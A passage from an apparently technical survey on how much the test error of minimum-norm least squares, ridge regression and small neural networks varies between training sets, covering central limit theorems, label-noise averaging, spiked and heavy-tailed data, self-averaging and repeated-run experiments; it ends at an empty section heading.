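They also consider a β drawn at random with independent normal coefficients and then taken as known. If r² is its expected squared length, the limiting variance is 2r⁴(1 − 1/γ), which is γ times the value for a fixed β of length r. The increase comes entirely from variation in the length of β between draws. In simulations of this case with γ = 3/2, the 95% intervals had coverage of 93.8%, 94.7% and 94.4% with 150, 300 and 450 features.

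The limiting variance for fixed β includes only the lost signal. For practical use, Li, Xie and Wang add the smaller contribution from fitted noise, which after division by p gives a total variance of

2|β|⁴(γ − 1)/(γ²p) + (σ⁴/p²)(2γ³/(γ − 1)⁴ + γ(ν₄ − 3)/(γ − 1)²).

The second term shrinks faster as p grows, but it has (γ − 1)⁴ in a denominator. With 1000 Gaussian features, 900 examples, |β| = 1 and σ² = 0.25, the second term is about six times as large as the first.

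The theorem for fixed β allows any direction of β and any inputs with independent standardised entries and a finite fourth moment. This is too general. Suppose only the first coefficient is non-zero. Let x₁ be the vector of the n training values of that feature, and let A be the matrix XXᵀ computed from all the other features. The lost signal is then exactly

|β|²/(1 + x₁ᵀA⁻¹x₁).

Given A, the variance of x₁ᵀA⁻¹x₁ is 2Tr(A⁻²) plus ν₄ − 3 times the sum of the squared diagonal entries of A⁻¹. Both terms are of the same order, so the limiting variance of the scaled lost signal becomes

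|β|⁴ · ((γ − 1)/γ²) · (2 + (ν₄ − 3)(γ − 1)/γ).

With twice as many features as examples, this variance is half the published value for ±1 features and 1.75 times the published value for Student-t features with six degrees of freedom. In the Student-t case, a nominal 95% interval would cover only about 86% of training sets. The published formula is right for Gaussian inputs. It is also right for other inputs if β is spread over many coefficients, because the extra term is then multiplied by Σⱼβⱼ⁴/|β|⁴, which tends to zero.

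### What averaging over label noise hides

With 200 examples and 100 Gaussian features, the relative spread of the noise-averaged error is about 2% by the theorem for p below n. This compares with about 20% for the excess error of single runs, each with its own label noise.

The gap is easiest to see with the inputs held fixed. For p below n, the excess error is a quadratic form in the noise,

excess error = εᵀMε, with M = X(XᵀX)⁻¹Σ(XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀ.

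The non-zero eigenvalues of M are 1/(ns₁), …, 1/(ns_p). If the noise is Gaussian, its components along the eigenvectors of M are independent, and

excess error = (σ²/n)(g₁²/s₁ + … + g_p²/s_p),

where g₁, …, g_p are independent standard normal variables. Averaging over label noise replaces every gᵢ² with 1. That leaves only the eigenvalues, which are rigid, and discards the gᵢ², which are independent and have variance 2 each. For fixed inputs, the variance of the sum is

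(2σ⁴/n²)(1/s₁² + … + 1/s_p²) ≈ 2σ⁴γ/(n(1 − γ)³).

At n = 200 and p = 100, this variance is 0.04σ⁴, so the standard deviation is 0.2σ². The variation in the eigenvalues adds 0.0004σ⁴ to the variance, a hundredth as much.

A central limit theorem for single runs follows from the same expression. Li, Xie and Wang use a theorem of Bai and Yao on quadratic forms to handle a random β, and the theorem applies equally to the noise vector ε. If the noise terms are independent of each other and of the inputs, with a finite fourth moment and excess kurtosis κ, then

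√n · (excess error − σ²γ/(1 − γ))

converges to a normal distribution with mean zero and variance

σ⁴(2γ/(1 − γ)³ + κγ²/(1 − γ)²).

The inputs need not be Gaussian. Their fourth moment is absent from the formula because it affects only the much smaller variation in the eigenvalues. The formula does depend on the excess kurtosis κ of the noise. With n = 200 and p = 100, the relative spread is 17% for noise that takes only the values +σ and −σ (κ = −2) and 23% for Laplace noise (κ = 3).

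At this size the normal approximation is adequate but misses some skewness. For Gaussian noise it puts the middle 90% of single runs between 0.67σ² and 1.33σ², whereas the exact F law for Gaussian data gives 0.71σ² to 1.38σ².

The simulated coverage figures of Li, Xie and Wang therefore do not apply to single runs, because their program computed the noise-averaged error directly from each matrix of inputs, without drawing labels. In their first setting, with 100 features and 150 examples, the 95% interval runs from about 1.90σ² to 2.18σ². Under the F law, only about 22% of single runs have an excess error in that range. With 400 features and 600 examples, this falls to about 11%, because the width of the interval shrinks like 1/p while the spread of single runs shrinks only like 1/√p.

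Averaging over the label noise can even reverse a comparison. The published version of *Asymptotic Normality and Confidence Intervals for Prediction Risk* (Li, Xie and Wang, 2021) concludes from the interval widths that over-parameterization makes prediction performance more random. This is true of the noise-averaged error, but not always of the error of a single run. With 200 examples, |β| = σ = 1 and isotropic Gaussian inputs, going from 100 to 400 features raises the standard deviation of the noise-averaged error from 0.020 to 0.037, but lowers that of a single run's excess error from 0.20 to 0.15. Label noise causes most of the single-run variation at both sizes, and its effect is smaller at 400 features.

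### When two runs can show that more data hurt

Nakkiran studied an effect in which more data makes the minimum-norm fit worse. Li, Xie and Wang wanted to show this effect for the error at a given size, not only for its limit. They plot a 95% band for the noise-averaged error with 100 features and between 1 and 200 examples. If the top of the band at one sample size lies below the bottom at a larger one, and both sizes are below 100, they count this as confirmation that more data increased the error. Their figure contains such pairs of sample sizes.

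The criterion works for the noise-averaged error, but two actual runs also differ in their label noise. The table is for 1000 isotropic Gaussian features, with |β| = 1 and σ² = 0.25. The third column uses the variance formula of Li, Xie and Wang, including the contribution from fitted noise. The last column uses the exact distributions for Gaussian data.

| Examples n | Mean excess error | 95% band, noise-averaged | Middle 95% of single runs |
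|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.75 | 0.71 to 0.79 | 0.69 to 0.81 |
| 600 | 0.78 | 0.73 to 0.82 | 0.70 to 0.86 |
| 700 | 0.89 | 0.84 to 0.93 | 0.77 to 1.01 |
| 900 | 2.37 | 2.30 to 2.44 | 1.8 to 3.1 |

Below the interpolation threshold, 500 examples is about the best sample size in this setting, so the average test error is higher in every later row. One run at 500 examples and one at 900 will almost always show the increase. At 500 and 600, even the noise-averaged bands overlap. A single pair of runs would rank these two sizes incorrectly about 31% of the time, and roughly 16 runs at each size would be needed for the difference in average error to be about twice its standard error.

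The case of 500 against 700 falls in between. The noise-averaged bands are separate, but the ranges for single runs overlap. Even so, only about 2% of pairs come out in the wrong order, because both runs have to be unusual in opposite directions. Requiring separate bands is therefore a stricter test than comparing the difference between two runs with its standard deviation. For either test, the analyst must know or estimate σ² and |β|, because the widths depend on both.

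### Inputs with a general covariance

When p is above n, the theorems of Li, Xie and Wang require isotropic inputs. With any other covariance, Σ does not cancel from the noise part of the error, (σ²/n)Tr(Σ̂⁺Σ), which then depends on how the eigenvectors of the sample covariance Σ̂ line up with those of Σ as well as on the eigenvalues of Σ̂.

*Generalized Linear Spectral Statistics of High-dimensional Sample Covariance Matrices and Its Applications* (2024) proves a central limit theorem for quantities of this kind, in which a fixed matrix multiplies a function of the sample covariance inside the trace. Li, Li and Wang (2026), in *On Eigenvector Statistics of Large-Dimensional Sample Covariance Matrices with Applications*, extend the theory to several such quantities at once and apply it to minimum-norm regression. Their method relies on the identity

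d/dt log det(Σ̂ − zI + tΣ) at t = 0 equals Tr((Σ̂ − zI)⁻¹Σ).

For negative z, the logarithm of the determinant is a sum over eigenvalues, and existing theorems describe how such sums vary together for several values of t. Li, Li and Wang show that this joint description still holds when the sums are differentiated with respect to t. They then extend the result from negative to complex z and recover Tr(Σ̂⁺Σ) by integrating around the non-zero eigenvalues.

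When p/n tends to a limit above 1, p times the deviation of the noise part from its deterministic equivalent converges to a normal distribution, with mean and variance given by contour integrals. The deterministic equivalent uses the actual p/n and eigenvalues of Σ, so the theorem needs no assumption about how quickly these approach their limits. In the isotropic case, the deterministic equivalent reduces to σ²/(γ − 1).

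The conditions are stricter in other respects. The entries of Z must have slightly more than four finite moments, and their fourth moment must be 3, which excludes ±1 features. All eigenvalues of Σ must lie between two fixed positive numbers. This excludes a common factor whose variance grows with p, and a covariance whose eigenvalues decay towards zero.

A second application in the same paper shows why a theorem about the limit of the loss is not enough to determine its spread. The loss is the average squared error of the sample covariance matrix as an estimate of Σ. Half the eigenvalues of Σ are 1 − k and half are 1 + k. To leading order the loss is p/n for every k, but its variance increases with k. When p = 2n, raising k from 0 to 0.9 increases the standard deviation by about 45%.

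The total noise-averaged error also includes the signal part βᵀΠΣΠβ, for which Li, Li and Wang do not prove a central limit theorem. They note that its fluctuations may depend on the direction of β relative to the eigenvectors of Σ. In the isotropic case with fixed β, the signal part fluctuates at order 1/√p and the noise part only at order 1/p. If the same orders hold for a general covariance, the theorem describes the smaller of these two sources of variation. It also excludes the label noise of a single run.

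### Theorems about predictions and coefficients

Two further groups of results allow general covariances and include label noise, but they concern different quantities. *Uncertainty of high-dimensional genetic data prediction with polygenic risk scores* (Fu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) studies scores that predict a trait such as height from a very large number of genetic variants, most with tiny effects. Researchers can often access only the summary Xᵀy, because privacy rules protect the individual records. One of the paper's two estimators divides this summary by n. The other resembles ridge regression but takes the covariance of the variants from a separate reference panel of people.

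Fu and colleagues prove central limit theorems for both estimators, covering one person's predicted value and the out-of-sample R² in a finite test cohort. The inputs need not be Gaussian, which matters because genetic variants take the values 0, 1 and 2. Only the theorems for the ridge-type estimator require n and p to grow in proportion.

Neither quantity is the test error. Fu and colleagues define R² as the squared cosine of the angle between the label and prediction vectors, so doubling every prediction changes the squared error but not R². Their R² also varies with the sampling of the test cohort, which by definition does not affect the test error of a fitted model. Even so, they conclude that an analyst who treats the fitted score as fixed can substantially underestimate the variance, which parallels the conclusion about label noise.

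*Central limit theorems for high-dimensional ridge regression under uniform subsampling* (Lam, Dörnemann and Dette, 2026) studies ridge regression when each training example is kept with probability r to save computing time. Its theorems concern a fixed linear combination c·β̂ of the fitted coefficients, such as a single coefficient or the difference between two. They require p/n to tend to a constant, the penalty to stay fixed, and the entries to be independent and standardised with bounded eighth moments. For c of length 1, the deviations are of order 1/√(rn).

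What counts as a deviation depends on the version of the theorem. With isotropic inputs, the centre is an explicit multiple of c·β, but the proof requires |β| to tend to zero. With a general covariance, β may keep its length. The centre then becomes

c·(I − λS)β,

where S is the inverse of the penalised sample covariance of the retained examples. This centre changes whenever the training inputs do. Subtracting it removes all the variation in how the penalty distorts the signal, so the normal distribution describes only the effect of label noise.

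A normal limit for each fixed combination of coefficients does not by itself give a normal limit for the test error, just as Louart's variance bound on the prediction at one input does not by itself bound the variance of the test error.

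## Data for which one training set stays unrepresentative

The variance bounds and central limit theorems all assume that the examples are independent and that no single example can change the fit much. Most also limit how strongly the features of one input depend on one another. When one of these assumptions fails, the test error can vary as much between training sets of a million examples as between training sets of a hundred.

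### One active feature per input

Suppose each input activates exactly one of m features, chosen at random with equal probability. The active feature is +1 or −1, again at random, and all the others are 0. The label is the active feature times its coefficient, without noise. Minimum-norm least squares then simply memorises. It recovers the coefficient of every feature that occurs in the training set and sets the rest to zero. A new input activates each feature with probability 1/m, so

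excess error = (1/m) × (sum of βᵢ² over the features that never occurred in training).

If the coefficients are scaled so that their squares add up to m, the number of features, always predicting zero gives an error of 1. A given feature is missing from all n training examples with probability (1 − 1/m)ⁿ, which is also the expected excess error. With 100 features and 100 examples, the expected excess error is 0.37, however the coefficients are distributed.

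The spread, however, depends on how the signal is divided among the coefficients. If all the coefficients are equal, the excess error is the fraction of features that never occurred in the training set. Counting these features is equivalent to counting the empty boxes after throwing balls into boxes at random, and the variance formula in *On moderate deviations in Poisson approximation* (2019) gives a standard deviation of 0.031. Nearly every run has an excess error between 0.30 and 0.43. If instead one coefficient is 10 and the rest are zero, the excess error is 0 when that feature occurs in the training set and 1 when it does not. The standard deviation is then 0.48, and estimating the mean as precisely as one run does with equal coefficients would require averaging about 240 runs.

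For the cases in between, let wᵢ = βᵢ²/m be the share of the signal in coefficient i, and let k = 1/Σwᵢ², which is roughly the number of coefficients that share the signal. With 100 features and 100 examples,

variance of the excess error = 0.233/k − 0.0014.

The relative spread is 132% for k = 1, about 40% for k = 10 and 8.5% for k = 100. Raising m and n together does not reduce the spread if k stays at 1. With a million features and a million examples, a run still scores either 0 or 1.

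The Efron–Stein inequality shows where the usual argument fails. Leaving out one of the 100 examples changes the error only if that example is the only one that activates the important feature. This has a probability of 0.0037, but when it happens, the error rises from 0 to 1. Summed over all the examples, the bound is 0.37, and it stays near that value whenever m and n grow together.

This problem can't be detected from the covariance matrix, because the features are uncorrelated and have equal variances. If they were Gaussian with the same covariance, 100 noiseless examples would determine all 100 coefficients, and every run would have zero excess error. Proofs for ridge regression replace a quadratic form xᵀMx with its mean, Tr(ΣM). Cheng and Montanari explain that their conditions on the inputs serve mainly to justify this step, and they leave inputs for which it fails as an open question.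 With one active feature, xᵀMx is a single diagonal entry of M, which varies with the draw.

With equal coefficients, the Gaussian formula gives 0 instead of 0.37, but the test error still concentrates. The formula can therefore be wrong even when the error varies little between training sets. Wen, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *When does Gaussian equivalence fail and how to fix it*, find the same in models whose features are random nonlinear functions of d Gaussian inputs, with n and p growing like d². If the target depends on only a few directions of the input, replacing the features with Gaussian ones gives the wrong test error whenever the training loss or the test loss is not squared error. The test error still approaches a definite limit, which they recover by adding a few non-Gaussian features to the Gaussian model.

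### Many contributions, weakly dependent

Suppose the excess error is a sum of K contributions with equal means, each with squared relative spread v, and every pair has correlation ρ. Then

squared relative spread of the sum = v · (1/K + ρ(1 − 1/K)).

The spread can persist because K stays small, as it does when one coefficient carries the signal, or because the contributions rise and fall together. If each contribution is a squared normal variable (v = 2) and ρ is 0.1, the relative spread never falls below 45%, however many contributions there are.

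### A few dominant directions

In many real data sets, the inputs vary far more in a few directions than in the rest. Statisticians represent this with the spiked covariance model, which *PCA consistency in high dimension, low sample size context* (2009) describes as a covariance matrix with a few eigenvalues above 1 and all the others equal to 1. The large eigenvalues are called spikes. For ordinary least squares with Gaussian data, a spike makes no difference because the covariance cancels out. When there are more features than examples, the effect of a spike depends on what the excess error consists of.

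Take one spike with variance s and p − 1 other features with variance 1, all Gaussian, and noiseless labels that depend only on the spike feature. If V is the variance of the labels, the algebra of the minimum-norm fit gives

excess error = V · (1 + q)/(1 + sq)², where q = χ²(n)/χ²(p − n)

and the two chi-square variables are independent. Replacing q with n/(p − n) gives the limiting mean that Li and Sonthalia (2025), in *Risk Phase Transitions in Spiked Regression*, derive for this case.

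Here too a single coefficient carries the whole signal, but the error concentrates because every example contains information about the spike and q combines all of it. The relative spread of q is about √(2/n + 2/(p − n)), and the relative spread of the excess error is at most about twice that. With 1,000 examples and far more features, the excess error's relative spread is at most 9%.

With ten examples the spread would be large for any p. A similar result holds for estimating the direction of a spike. According to *Surprising Asymptotic Conical Structure in Critical Sample Eigen-Directions* (2013), the angle between the estimated and true directions stays random if the dimension grows while the number of examples is fixed, and the randomness disappears as the sample grows. *A General Framework For Consistency of Principal Component Analysis* (2012) shows that whether the direction can be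 recovered at all depends on the ratio p/(ns), which is roughly the inverse of the product sq in the regression formula.

Test error can also be very large on average yet vary little between training sets. Li and Sonthalia call overfitting benign, tempered or catastrophic according to whether the expected excess error tends to zero, a positive number or infinity as p/n grows. In this model with |β| = 1, overfitting is catastrophic when the spike's variance grows in proportion to p/n, and benign only when it grows faster than (p/n)². For s = p/n, the excess error approaches s/4, but its relative spread is only about √(2/n), or 4.5% with 1,000 examples, so every training set gives a similarly large error.

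A spike does harm concentration when noise in its own coefficient makes up most of the excess error. Suppose that every pair of features has correlation ½ and that the labels depend on the average of all the features, plus noise with variance 1. Mahdaviyeh and Naulet (2019), in *Risk of the Least Squares Minimum Norm Estimator*, use equally correlated features as an example of a natural spike, since the largest eigenvalue then grows in proportion to p. The fit recovers the signal almost perfectly, and what remains is approximately

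excess error = g²/n + n/(p − n),

where g is a standard normal variable. The term g²/n comes from noise in the spike's coefficient. The other term comes from noise spread over all the remaining directions, and it hardly varies when n is large. For 1,000 examples:

| Features p | Mean excess error | Standard deviation | Relative spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.112 | 0.0055 | 5% |
| 100,000 | 0.011 | 0.0015 | 14% |
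| 1,000,000 | 0.0020 | 0.0014 | 71% |
| 100,000,000 | 0.0010 | 0.0014 | 140% |

Adding features improves the fit but makes a single run less representative of the mean excess error. Mahdaviyeh and Naulet prove that the error vanishes relative to the error of always predicting zero if the spikes are strong and the target lies mostly along them. Their bound on the effect of noise has the same two parts, one of order (number of spikes)/n and one of order n/p. But they average over the label noise, which replaces g² with 1, removing nearly all the variation in the last two rows. With 50 equally strong spikes instead of one, g² would become a sum of 50 such squares, so the relative spread could not rise much above 20%.

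### Heavy tails

An input has an elliptical distribution if it is a Gaussian vector, possibly stretched along some directions, multiplied by a random scale shared by all its features. The features can be uncorrelated and still strongly dependent, because when one is unusually large in magnitude, the others are more likely to be large too. *Universality in block dependent linear models with applications to nonparametric regression* (2024) warns that too much dependence within an input can invalidate results derived for Gaussian data, although it extends such results to features that are dependent within blocks.

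In *High-dimensional robust regression under heavy-tailed data*, Adomaityte, Defilippis and colleagues (2023) calculate exact limits for regression with elliptical inputs and noise, including cases where the scales are so heavy-tailed that the variance is infinite. Heavy-tailed inputs alone therefore need not prevent convergence. When p grows in proportion to n, an enormous input determines the fit in only one of p directions. It can even improve the fit, because its label contains a large signal and only an ordinary amount of noise. For ridge regression, Adomaityte and colleagues find that the excess error decays at the same rate for all elliptical inputs with finite variance, and can decay much faster when the variance is infinite.

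The situation is worse if each example's scale multiplies its noise as well as its input, and the scales are so uneven that each is vastly larger than the next. Squared loss weights an example by the square of its scale, so least squares fits the p largest examples almost exactly and ignores the rest. With 1,000 examples and 500 features, the fit in effect uses only 500 examples. That puts it exactly at the interpolation threshold, where the test error of one run is a poor guide to that of any other.

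Heavy tails can also arise in each feature separately. In simulations from *Universality of regularized regression estimators in high dimensions* (2022), the errors of ridge regression and the lasso follow the Gaussian prediction when the inputs and the noise have Student-t distributions with 3.5 degrees of freedom. The agreement gradually breaks down as the degrees of freedom fall toward 2.5. This suggests a threshold near 3, but nobody has proved it.

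Outliers in the labels make a single training set less representative than outliers in the inputs do. For Gaussian inputs and p well below n, the excess error is ‖ε‖², the sum of the squared noise terms, times a factor that hardly varies between training sets in large problems. If the noise has a Cauchy distribution, whose variance is infinite, the largest noise term accounts for at least half of ‖ε‖² on average, no matter how many examples there are. The upper quartile of the excess error is then about 13 times the lower quartile at every large n.

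The error can have a heavy tail even if the data do not. Zhu and Lu trace this to a single tiny eigenvalue of the sample covariance, which can raise the error of minimum-norm least squares by a fixed amount when it is of order 1/n. They prove that the probability of such an increase is about n^(−|1 − γ|n/2), where γ = p/n, for a wide class of inputs with bounded densities and light tails. With 100 examples and 50 features, that is roughly 10⁻⁵⁰, too small to affect whether two ordinary runs agree. With a fixed ridge penalty, the probability is smaller still, at most of order e^(−cn²) for some c > 0, because one tiny eigenvalue can no longer raise the error much and a large part of the spectrum would have to shift.

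Zhu and Lu's comparison applies to the error averaged over label noise. In a single run, unusually large label noise can raise the error by a modest fixed amount with probability of order e^(−cn), far greater than either of the probabilities they compare. Label noise therefore hides the advantage of ridge regression for deviations of that size.

### Examples that share a factor

Examples from the same laboratory, hospital or production batch often share something, such as an instrument's calibration, so n of them can contain much less information than n independent draws.

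Suppose each laboratory adds its own random offset, with mean zero and variance 1, to every label it measures. The ordinary noise also has variance 1. An analyst fits 1,000 isotropic Gaussian features and an intercept to 2,000 examples, and wants to predict labels from laboratories in general. If all the examples come from one laboratory, the intercept absorbs that laboratory's offset b, which shifts every prediction by b. This adds b² to the excess error, and more data from that laboratory won't reduce it.

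If the examples are split equally among several laboratories, the average offset is smaller, but the differences between laboratories act as extra label noise. At these sizes the two effects balance, so the mean excess error is about 2 in every row of the table and only the spread changes.

| Laboratories | Examples from each | Relative spread of excess error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,000 | 71% |
| 10 | 200 | 23% |
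| 100 | 20 | 9% |
| 2,000 | 1 | 6% |

With few laboratories, the spread depends mainly on their number. An analyst with data from one laboratory may not notice the problem, because held-out examples from that laboratory share the offset b and the model will predict them well. Bootstrapping or splitting the examples would not reveal it either, since every part of the data contains the same b.

An offset is a mild case because it affects only one coefficient. If the shared factor changed many coefficients by small independent amounts, the squares of those changes would average out, and the excess error would be larger but still predictable from one run. A factor shared by most of the data prevents the test error from concentrating only when it also accounts for most of that error.

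### When the expected excess error tends to zero

Concentration in absolute terms means that the standard deviation of the error becomes small, which is uninformative if the mean shrinks just as quickly. In the example with 100 million correlated features, the total test error varies by only 0.14% between training sets, yet in about a third of pairs of runs, one excess error is more than ten times the other. A guarantee that the excess error lies within 0.01 of its mean would be correct but useless, because the mean is 0.001. This problem always arises in benign overfitting, where the excess error tends to zero by definition.

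Cheng and Montanari's multiplicative bounds suit this situation better, but they apply to the error averaged over label noise, and in this example nearly all the variation comes from that noise.

When each input has one active feature, the relative spread can even increase as the training set grows. With 1,000 examples and 100 equally likely features with equal coefficients, about 99.6% of training sets contain every feature and have an excess error of exactly zero. The other 0.4% raise the mean to 0.00004, and the relative spread is about 1,500%.

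Real features, such as words in a text, occur with very unequal frequencies. If every coefficient is 1, the excess error is the total probability of the features that have not yet occurred, called the missing mass. Hutter (2021), in *Learning Curve Theory*, studies a memorising classifier whose expected error has the same form. When the i-th most common feature occurs with frequency proportional to i^(−(1 + α)), the expected error falls like n^(−α/(1 + α)). *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026) contrasts this power law with the exponential fall for equal frequencies.

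*Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (Ben-Hamou, Boucheron and Ohannessian, 2014) shows that, for power-law frequencies, the variance of the missing mass is of the same order as the expected number of features that occur exactly twice, divided by n². With α = 1, the relative spread falls like n^(−1/4), so one run becomes representative only slowly as n grows. By direct calculation, the spread is about 12% for 1,000 examples and 2% for a million.

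If each feature is half as common as the one before, the excess error has a mean of about 1.44/n and a standard deviation of about 1.04/n, a relative spread of 72% at every large n. Very common features have almost certainly occurred in the training set, and missing a very rare one adds almost no error, so only the few features with frequencies near 1/n matter. Their number does not grow with n, as it would under a power law, so in this setting a heavy tail of rare features helps the error concentrate around its mean. Mossel and Ohannessian (2015), in *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass*, use a modified version of the halving sequence to prove that no estimator can learn the missing mass to within a small relative error for every distribution.

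Hutter reports that the standard deviation of the error is much larger than its mean when n is large, so an experimenter must average more and more runs as n grows. This error is for a single random test input and can only be 0 or 1, so most of its variation comes from the test input rather than the training set. When Hutter averages the error over the first N predictions of one run, the relative spread falls like N^(−1/(2 + 2α)), which is again N^(−1/4) for α = 1, so a single long run is enough.

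### Self-averaging

The same problem arises in disordered materials, which contain impurities at random but fixed positions. A property such as conductivity differs between samples of the same material, just as test error differs between training sets. Physicists call the property self-averaging if one large sample gives nearly the same value as the average over many.

The usual test is the relative variance, which is the variance across samples divided by the squared mean, or the square of the relative spread. *Lack of Self-Averaging in Critical Disordered Systems* notes that if the relative variance falls as the system grows, a simulation of a larger system needs fewer samples for the same accuracy. *Self-Averaging, Distribution of Pseudo-Critical Temperatures and Finite Size Scaling* considers a strong form of self-averaging, in which the relative variance falls in inverse proportion to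 the system's volume. The test error of ridge regression with a fixed penalty behaves the same way in the proportional regime, where its relative variance falls like 1/n.

Self-averaging can fail at a critical point, where a material is about to change phase. Far from that point, a large sample consists of many regions that vary almost independently, so their differences cancel. At the critical point, correlations extend across the whole sample, so a larger sample need not contain more independent regions. A standard example is the conductivity of a network with randomly missing links, which is not self-averaging at the density where a connected path across the network first appears.

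A large relative variance can come from a few training sets with very large test error. *A Spectral Renormalization-Group View of Learning* (Martin, 2026) rules out this case by also bounding the fourth moment of the relative deviation. If the relative variance then stays above a positive constant, a fixed fraction of training sets must have test error far from the mean at every size.

Martin proposes that learning in a neural network is strongest at the boundary where self-averaging fails. In many trained layers with weight matrix W, the density of the large eigenvalues λ of WᵀW falls roughly as λ^(−α), and Martin places the boundary at α = 2. The average eigenvalue is stable when α is above 2, but the few largest eigenvalues can dominate it when α is below 2, which Martin associates with overfitting. At α = 2, each range from λ to 2λ in this tail contributes equally to the average.

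There are three kinds of evidence. First, fits to thousands of layers from hundreds of well-trained models often give an exponent near 2, and Martin adds recent fits for OpenAI's GPT-OSS models and Alibaba's Qwen2.5. Second, in a long training run on images of handwritten digits, test accuracy peaked after about a million steps, as α approached 2. Accuracy then fell as outlying eigenvalues appeared that persisted even after the weights were randomly shuffled, and α later dropped below 2. Third, there is a scaling argument for why 2 should be special, which Martin says does not by itself prove the full theory.

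None of this evidence measures how much test error varies between independent training sets. The average eigenvalue of a layer is supposed to stop self-averaging, but its link to test error depends on a further approximate theory. Other mechanisms could also explain an exponent near 2 in good models.

Martin suggests that the principle holds for all related learning algorithms, not only neural networks. If the principle is meant to cover test error, ridge regression is a counterexample. With isotropic features in the proportional regime, the penalty that minimises the expected error approaches a positive constant, so the best-tuned fit is well inside the self-averaging region.

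## What repeated runs show in simulations and on real data

An experimenter can measure the spread of test error directly by training many times, but how to interpret that spread depends on what changes between runs. In least squares, only the training set can change. Training a neural network also involves random choices, such as the initial weights and the order of the examples, all set by a number called the random seed. Many experimenters change only the seed and keep the same training set. The interpretation also depends on whether they measure error on one fixed test set or over the whole distribution of new examples.

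### Simulated perceptrons

In the 1990s, statistical physicists calculated the average error of simple learning systems in the limit of infinite size, and some checked how well the limit described small systems. *Learning in large linear perceptrons* (Sollich, 1994) covers the linear perceptron, which amounts to ridge regression with isotropic Gaussian inputs, and expands the mean excess error in powers of 1/p, where p is the number of features. With fewer than 0.8 or more than 1.72 examples per feature, the first correction is less than 5/p of the limiting value, whatever the penalty and noise level, so with 100 features the limit is within about 5% of the mean.

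This accuracy applies only to the mean, and single runs can vary much more. Barber (1996) makes the general point in *Finite Size Effects in Neural Network Algorithms* that real networks are finite, so anyone who relies on the infinite limit should also calculate the variance.

Buhot, Torres Moreno and Gordon (1997), in *Finite size scaling of the bayesian perceptron*, measured both the shift in the mean and the spread between runs. Their perceptron is a classifier that outputs the sign of a weighted sum. A "teacher" perceptron labels random inputs made of +1s and −1s, without noise, and a "student" learns from these examples by minimising a cost designed to give the lowest possible expected error. Nakkiran's plots show 50 trials at each sample size, but Buhot and colleagues used between 500 and 20,000 fresh training sets for each combination of n and p. They needed no test set, because the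 student's error over the whole distribution follows from the angle between its weights and the teacher's. (The formula is exact for Gaussian inputs and a good approximation for ±1 inputs when p is large.)

With n/p held fixed, the mean test error was below its infinite-size limit by an amount proportional to 1/p, while the standard deviation across training sets fell only like 1/√p. Quadrupling both n and p therefore cuts the gap between the mean and the limit to a quarter, but only halves the standard deviation. A model trained on one random set may well have a higher error than the limit, even though the mean is lower. Because the ratio of the standard deviation to the gap grows like √p, the number of runs needed to detect the gap grows in proportion to p.

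Ordinary least squares with Gaussian data has the same two rates, even though its loss and type of output differ from the perceptron's. Buhot and colleagues also found that the way both effects depend on n/p changes near n/p = 2. They suggested a link to the perceptron's capacity, the ratio up to which it can usually fit arbitrary labels, but had no theory for the finite-size corrections.

### Fifty training sets at every size

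Experiments on real data seldom redraw the training set. In *A Tale of Two Variances*, Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026) redrew it 50 times at each of nine sizes from 10 to 2,000 examples, with a new random initialisation each time. They used six regression data sets. One was synthetic, another came from Make Regression, a standard software routine, and the other four covered robot kinematics (Kin8nm), protein structure, electricity use in Tetouan and bicycle hire in Seoul. The test set was a fixed 30% of each data set.

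The networks predict a distribution for each outcome instead of a single number. Zhan and colleagues score them with the continuous ranked probability score, which compares the predicted distribution with the actual outcome. Lower scores are better, and for a single-number prediction the score is the absolute error. Of the four methods, one uses a network that predicts a mean and a variance for each input, and another uses an ensemble of five such networks. The other two, MC Dropout and Bayes by Backprop, average over random versions of a network.

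On Kin8nm, the single network behaved very differently from MC Dropout:

| Training examples | Single network, mean ± standard deviation | Relative spread | MC Dropout, mean ± standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.62 ± 0.11 | 18% | 0.42 ± 0.02 |
| 200 | 0.65 ± 0.22 | 34% | 0.32 ± 0.02 |
| 500 | 0.83 ± 0.34 | 40% | 0.24 ± 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 0.27 ± 0.01 | about 4% | 0.21 ± 0.00 |

At 500 examples, only 14% of the single-network runs scored within 10% of the 50-run mean. The peak stayed at the same size when Zhan and colleagues used 20 or 30 repetitions instead of 50. For Seoul bicycle hire, they report a relative spread of 93.6% at 100 examples, with 5.9% of runs within 10% of the mean. The mean and standard deviation they list for the same case, 0.95 and 0.48, imply a spread of about 50%, but one run is a poor estimate of the mean by either figure.

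Zhan and colleagues recommend using the variance at each training size to identify where single runs fail. Its rank correlation with the relative error of a single run is at least 0.966 on each of five data sets. This is almost inevitable, because that relative error is the standard deviation of the 50 scores divided by their mean. The more informative result is that the failures are concentrated at certain training sizes. An experimenter who tests only 100 and 1,000 examples on Kin8nm would miss the sizes where single runs are least reliable, and finding those sizes takes repeated runs.

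A large spread can also come from a single run. For Bayes by Backprop on the protein data with 200 examples, the mean score was 2.50 and the standard deviation 14.09, a relative spread of about 560%. Forty-nine runs near 0.5 and one near 100 would give these numbers. No run was within 10% of the mean, although nearly all probably had similar scores. Zhan and colleagues attribute this spread to occasional failures of the training procedure.

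### Is this the interpolation threshold?

The Kin8nm results resemble those of minimum-norm least squares near p = n, where the mean error and its spread both rise and then fall as training data is added. Zhan and colleagues mention this threshold as one possible contributor. But with eight input features, their network has about 4,900 weights, more than twice the number of examples in the largest training set, so by a simple parameter count it is on the same side of the threshold at every training set size. MC Dropout, which uses a network of the same size, shows no peak.

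Their experiments point to the loss function instead. For a predicted mean m and variance v, the standard loss on an outcome y is

½ log v + (y − m)²/(2v).

The derivative of the loss with respect to m is −(y − m)/v. When a network predicts badly, it can reduce the loss by raising v, but a large v then shrinks the derivative and slows the correction of m. With a modified loss, β-NLL, the derivative shrinks only as 1/√v at the setting used. This loss removed the mid-size peak on Kin8nm, and the variance fell steadily as the training set grew. A power law in n then explained 95% of the variation in the logarithm of the variance, up from 16%. The change also made the variance fall steadily for Tetouan electricity and Seoul bicycles.

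Neither training for four times as long nor choosing the best of ten initialisations on validation data removed the peak. Make Regression, whose labels are nearly linear in the features, had no peak at intermediate sample sizes with any method. The loss therefore seems to be the main cause, though Zhan and colleagues say they can't separate its effect from that of a sensitive intermediate sample size. Linear regression with squared error has no learned variance, so this failure cannot occur there.

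### One test set or the whole distribution

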